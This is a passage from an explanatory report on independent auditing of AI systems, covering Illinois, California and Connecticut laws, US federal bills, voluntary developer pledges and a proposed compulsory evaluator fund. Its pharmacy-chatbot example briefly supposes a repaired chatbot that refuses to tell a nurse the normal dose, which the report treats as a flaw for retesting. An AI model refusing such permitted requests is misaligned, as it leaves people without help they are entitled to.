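The Act also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't list the auditor, so an employee who tells the auditor something that a manager wants kept quiet may have to rely on other laws for protection. This matters because OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

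### California and Connecticut

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. One of them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees don't depend on the result.

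The other bill sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone selling or carrying out an audit of the kind it covers must be registered, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct. The rule on jobs became weaker over the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have barred an auditor from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months. The final version bars her from seeking or accepting a job there only while she is working on the audit, though it also has a general ban on relationships that would impair her independence.

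Connecticut's governor signed a pilot program into law on June 2 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). From October 2027, the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations to verify AI models for companies that volunteer. The pilot ends in March 2031.

In a statement from Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield said that "government sets the safety outcomes" and licensed experts verify them. In Connecticut's version, however, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with its own measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant, according to the official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Definitions could therefore differ between IVOs, and a developer could shop for the easiest one to meet, as banks once did with credit ratings.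 The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the harm it was supposed to avoid because of a serious fault in the IVO's methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, which is too soon to learn much about rare harms.

| | EU code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Connecticut HB 5222 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
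| Status in late 2026 | In use; voluntary to sign | Law; audits from January 2028 | Law; IVO criteria due by 2028, auditor register by 2029 | Law; pilot from October 2027 |
| Who must undergo a check | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who chooses the tester | Developer | Developer | The company that wants an audit | The company, from up to five approved IVOs |
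| Who pays | No set rule | Developer | The company may pay | No rule in the official analysis |
| Access | Adequate access, information and time | All materials reasonably necessary | No set right | Depends on the IVO's programme |
| Who sees the result | AI Office | Public and state, with redactions | The audited company | Attorney general receives data and a yearly report |
| After a bad result | Developer must reconsider whether the risk is acceptable | Attorney general may sue over violations | No set consequence | IVO can suspend verification |

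Elsewhere, Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for them.

### Proposals in Congress

Kalkar and colleagues describe two federal proposals that would require checks every six months, twice as often as Illinois does. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have independent verification organisations (IVOs) audit frontier models for catastrophic risks. CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would license these IVOs. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would have IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department assess the largest developers. Neither proposal had become law by October, and any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the next one begins in January 2027.

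The June draft would also override some state laws on AI. If Congress passed it before 2028 and it covered Illinois's SB 315, the first audit under that law might never take place. Illinois itself lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

### Voluntary promises

Developers' own policies promise outside testing, but with qualifications. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to it "as appropriate", and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible".

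The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations. OpenAI presented its November pilots with embedded evaluators as meeting its commitments under the accord. It evidently thinks the accord calls for some outside assessment, on terms the company can negotiate.

In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

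A company can hardly break a promise to test its systems "when appropriate" if it decides for itself when testing is appropriate. A state can sue over a specific promise, as California has done with OpenAI, so a company's lawyers may prefer vague ones.

### How an IVO would check a product

Kalkar and colleagues give much more detail than the state laws do about how an IVO should work. Suppose lawmakers decided that chatbots giving medical advice need an independent check, and an IVO had to examine the pharmacy chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of painkiller.

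1. Designation. An oversight body decides which organisations can do which kinds of work. An IVO that is good at judging classroom tutors wouldn't automatically qualify to check medical advice. The body doesn't evaluate AI itself, but it reviews some of the IVOs' work, partly at random, and can withdraw a designation.

2. Evaluation plan. Before testing, the IVO writes down its question, the version of the chatbot, the people who will use it, the methods and the evidence it needs. It has to record and justify later changes, which makes it harder to drop a test quietly because the result was awkward.

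3. Access. The large developer knows how it trained the model, the software company has the chatbot's instructions, and the pharmacy has the complaints. The IVO may need all of these. In Michigan, the state auditor struggled to examine an algorithm for unemployment benefits because the benefits agency relied on an outside developer for the data and didn't supply complete records on time. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers share such information with the IVO.

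4. Findings. The IVO ties each conclusion to its evidence and limits it to the version and use it examined. It can also conclude that it had too little evidence, so a company can't pass by withholding records.

5. Company response. The software company repairs the flaw or disputes the finding. A panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work gives an opinion on technical disputes.

6. Retest. The IVO checks that the repair works and hasn't caused new problems, such as a chatbot that now refuses to tell a nurse the normal dose.

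7. Public statement. The public learns what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. The full report goes to the company and the oversight body, while the developer and the pharmacy each get the findings that concern them, without the other's secrets.

Regulators, courts, insurers and customers, not the IVO, would decide matters such as whether the pharmacy can keep using the chatbot. They would use the IVO's findings as evidence.

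Keeping the findings current would be difficult. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an IVO review its findings whenever the underlying model changes. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a public statement could be out of date before most customers had read it.

### A compulsory fund

If the software company hired the independent verification organization (IVO), the IVO would have the same reasons to be lenient as any other commercial evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies instead pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a common fund. An administrator would assign the evaluators and pay them, and neither companies nor IVOs would help govern it. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported much more truthfully under a package of rules that included random assignment and central payment.

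IVOs would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the skill and security requirements, and could rotate work among qualified IVOs. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't choose a more lenient one. Evaluators would earn their fee by completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of how many flaws they found. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

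The fund has to be compulsory because donors can stop paying into a voluntary one. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still relies on the company for more.

An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. A developer that objected to handing over its training records would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting the IVO read them on site, and the authority's decision would bind both sides. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets large online platforms propose alternatives to handing over data that researchers are entitled to. OpenAI's embedded evaluators currently have no such arbiter.

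Arbitration would have to be quick. If it took three months and the developer released a new model every two months, the ruling would concern a model that the company had already replaced. Giving the evaluator access while she waits would solve this, but if the developer then won its case, she would already have read what it wanted to withhold.

### Accountants and drug reviewers

The proposal borrows from the oversight of financial auditors. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Those companies and some financial firms must fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the proposed fund for AI evaluators would be stricter in this respect.

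Inspection alone hasn't made financial auditors reliable. The board's inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But 46% is still high for a profession that has detailed standards and has been inspected for two decades.

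Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) reviews of new drugs. The companies run the clinical trials, and FDA staff examine the results and can refuse to let a drug be sold. An independent verification organization would do more of its own testing than the FDA does, but it couldn't stop the launch of an AI system.

The FDA's experience also suggests that companies can still exert some pressure when they pay through a central body. Drug companies' fees came with target dates for the FDA's decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before these dates had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. AI developers would probably also want fast decisions in return for their money.

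### Objections to compulsory checks

There may be too few qualified evaluators, but how much this matters depends on what the law requires. Suppose six developers each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment took six people four months, as Apollo Research's project at OpenAI did. That would occupy 24 people full-time, which seems manageable. But Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to check AI in schools, hospitals and offices. If 5,000 products each needed three people for a month every year, that would occupy another 1,250 people full-time. Kalkar and colleagues suggest phasing in the requirements and spending part of the fund on training. They would also test evaluators' skill, sometimes with planted cases.

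Even skilled evaluators may lack sound methods. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, Citizen Portal reports. A supporter compared AI audits to audited financial statements, but accountants have had much longer to define revenue than evaluators have had to define deception. Kalkar and colleagues would have IVOs verify only what they can already measure reliably and disclose when no sound method exists. Illinois avoids much of the problem because an auditor can check whether a company ran the assessment it promised, even if nobody knows how to prove a model safe. However, the assessment itself could be worthless, and readers might mistake a clean audit for evidence that the model is safe.

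Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Late changes to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. California's working groups on IVO standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. Rules written without engineers would probably work badly, but these companies would benefit from easy standards. Kalkar and colleagues propose that different people write the standards, apply them, check the evaluators and pay for the work. This should help, although an administrator who deals with the same few developers every year might gradually adopt their views.

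Small companies have more reason to worry about cost. A $300,000 evaluation would cost a company with $500 million in yearly revenue 0.06% of that revenue, but a company with $2 million would spend 15%. Illinois exempts smaller developers, and sliding-scale fees would make a wider scheme more affordable. But size is a poor guide to which products need checking, because a small company's chatbot can give advice that poisons a patient just as easily as a large company's can. Kalkar and colleagues would instead decide by how a product is used, and would accept a company's own tests or existing industry rules where those are enough.

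The remaining worry is that companies will seek approval mainly to protect themselves in court. In California, an audit that follows the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Connecticut is more specific about when a company can use an IVO's verification in its defense. If an IVO had verified only that the pharmacy chatbot didn't leak personal data, the software company couldn't use this to defend itself against a patient who took a dangerous dose. If the IVO had verified the medical advice, the company could use it, unless it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a repair that the IVO required. It couldn't use either verification to defend itself against the attorney general.

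Companies may not join a voluntary scheme without some legal benefit, but that benefit can also make them less careful. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay for 30% of $100 million in harm would spend $20 million to repair a flaw. If approval cut its share to 15%, the $20 million repair would save it only $15 million. In Connecticut, a company loses the protection if it ignores flaws that the IVO finds, but it would still have less reason to look for flaws that the IVO missed.

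The federal draft from June would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. A small IVO may need some protection, since one large claim could close it. But an IVO that can't be sued for carelessness has less to lose by being lenient. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance, would keep small IVOs in business while still penalising carelessness.
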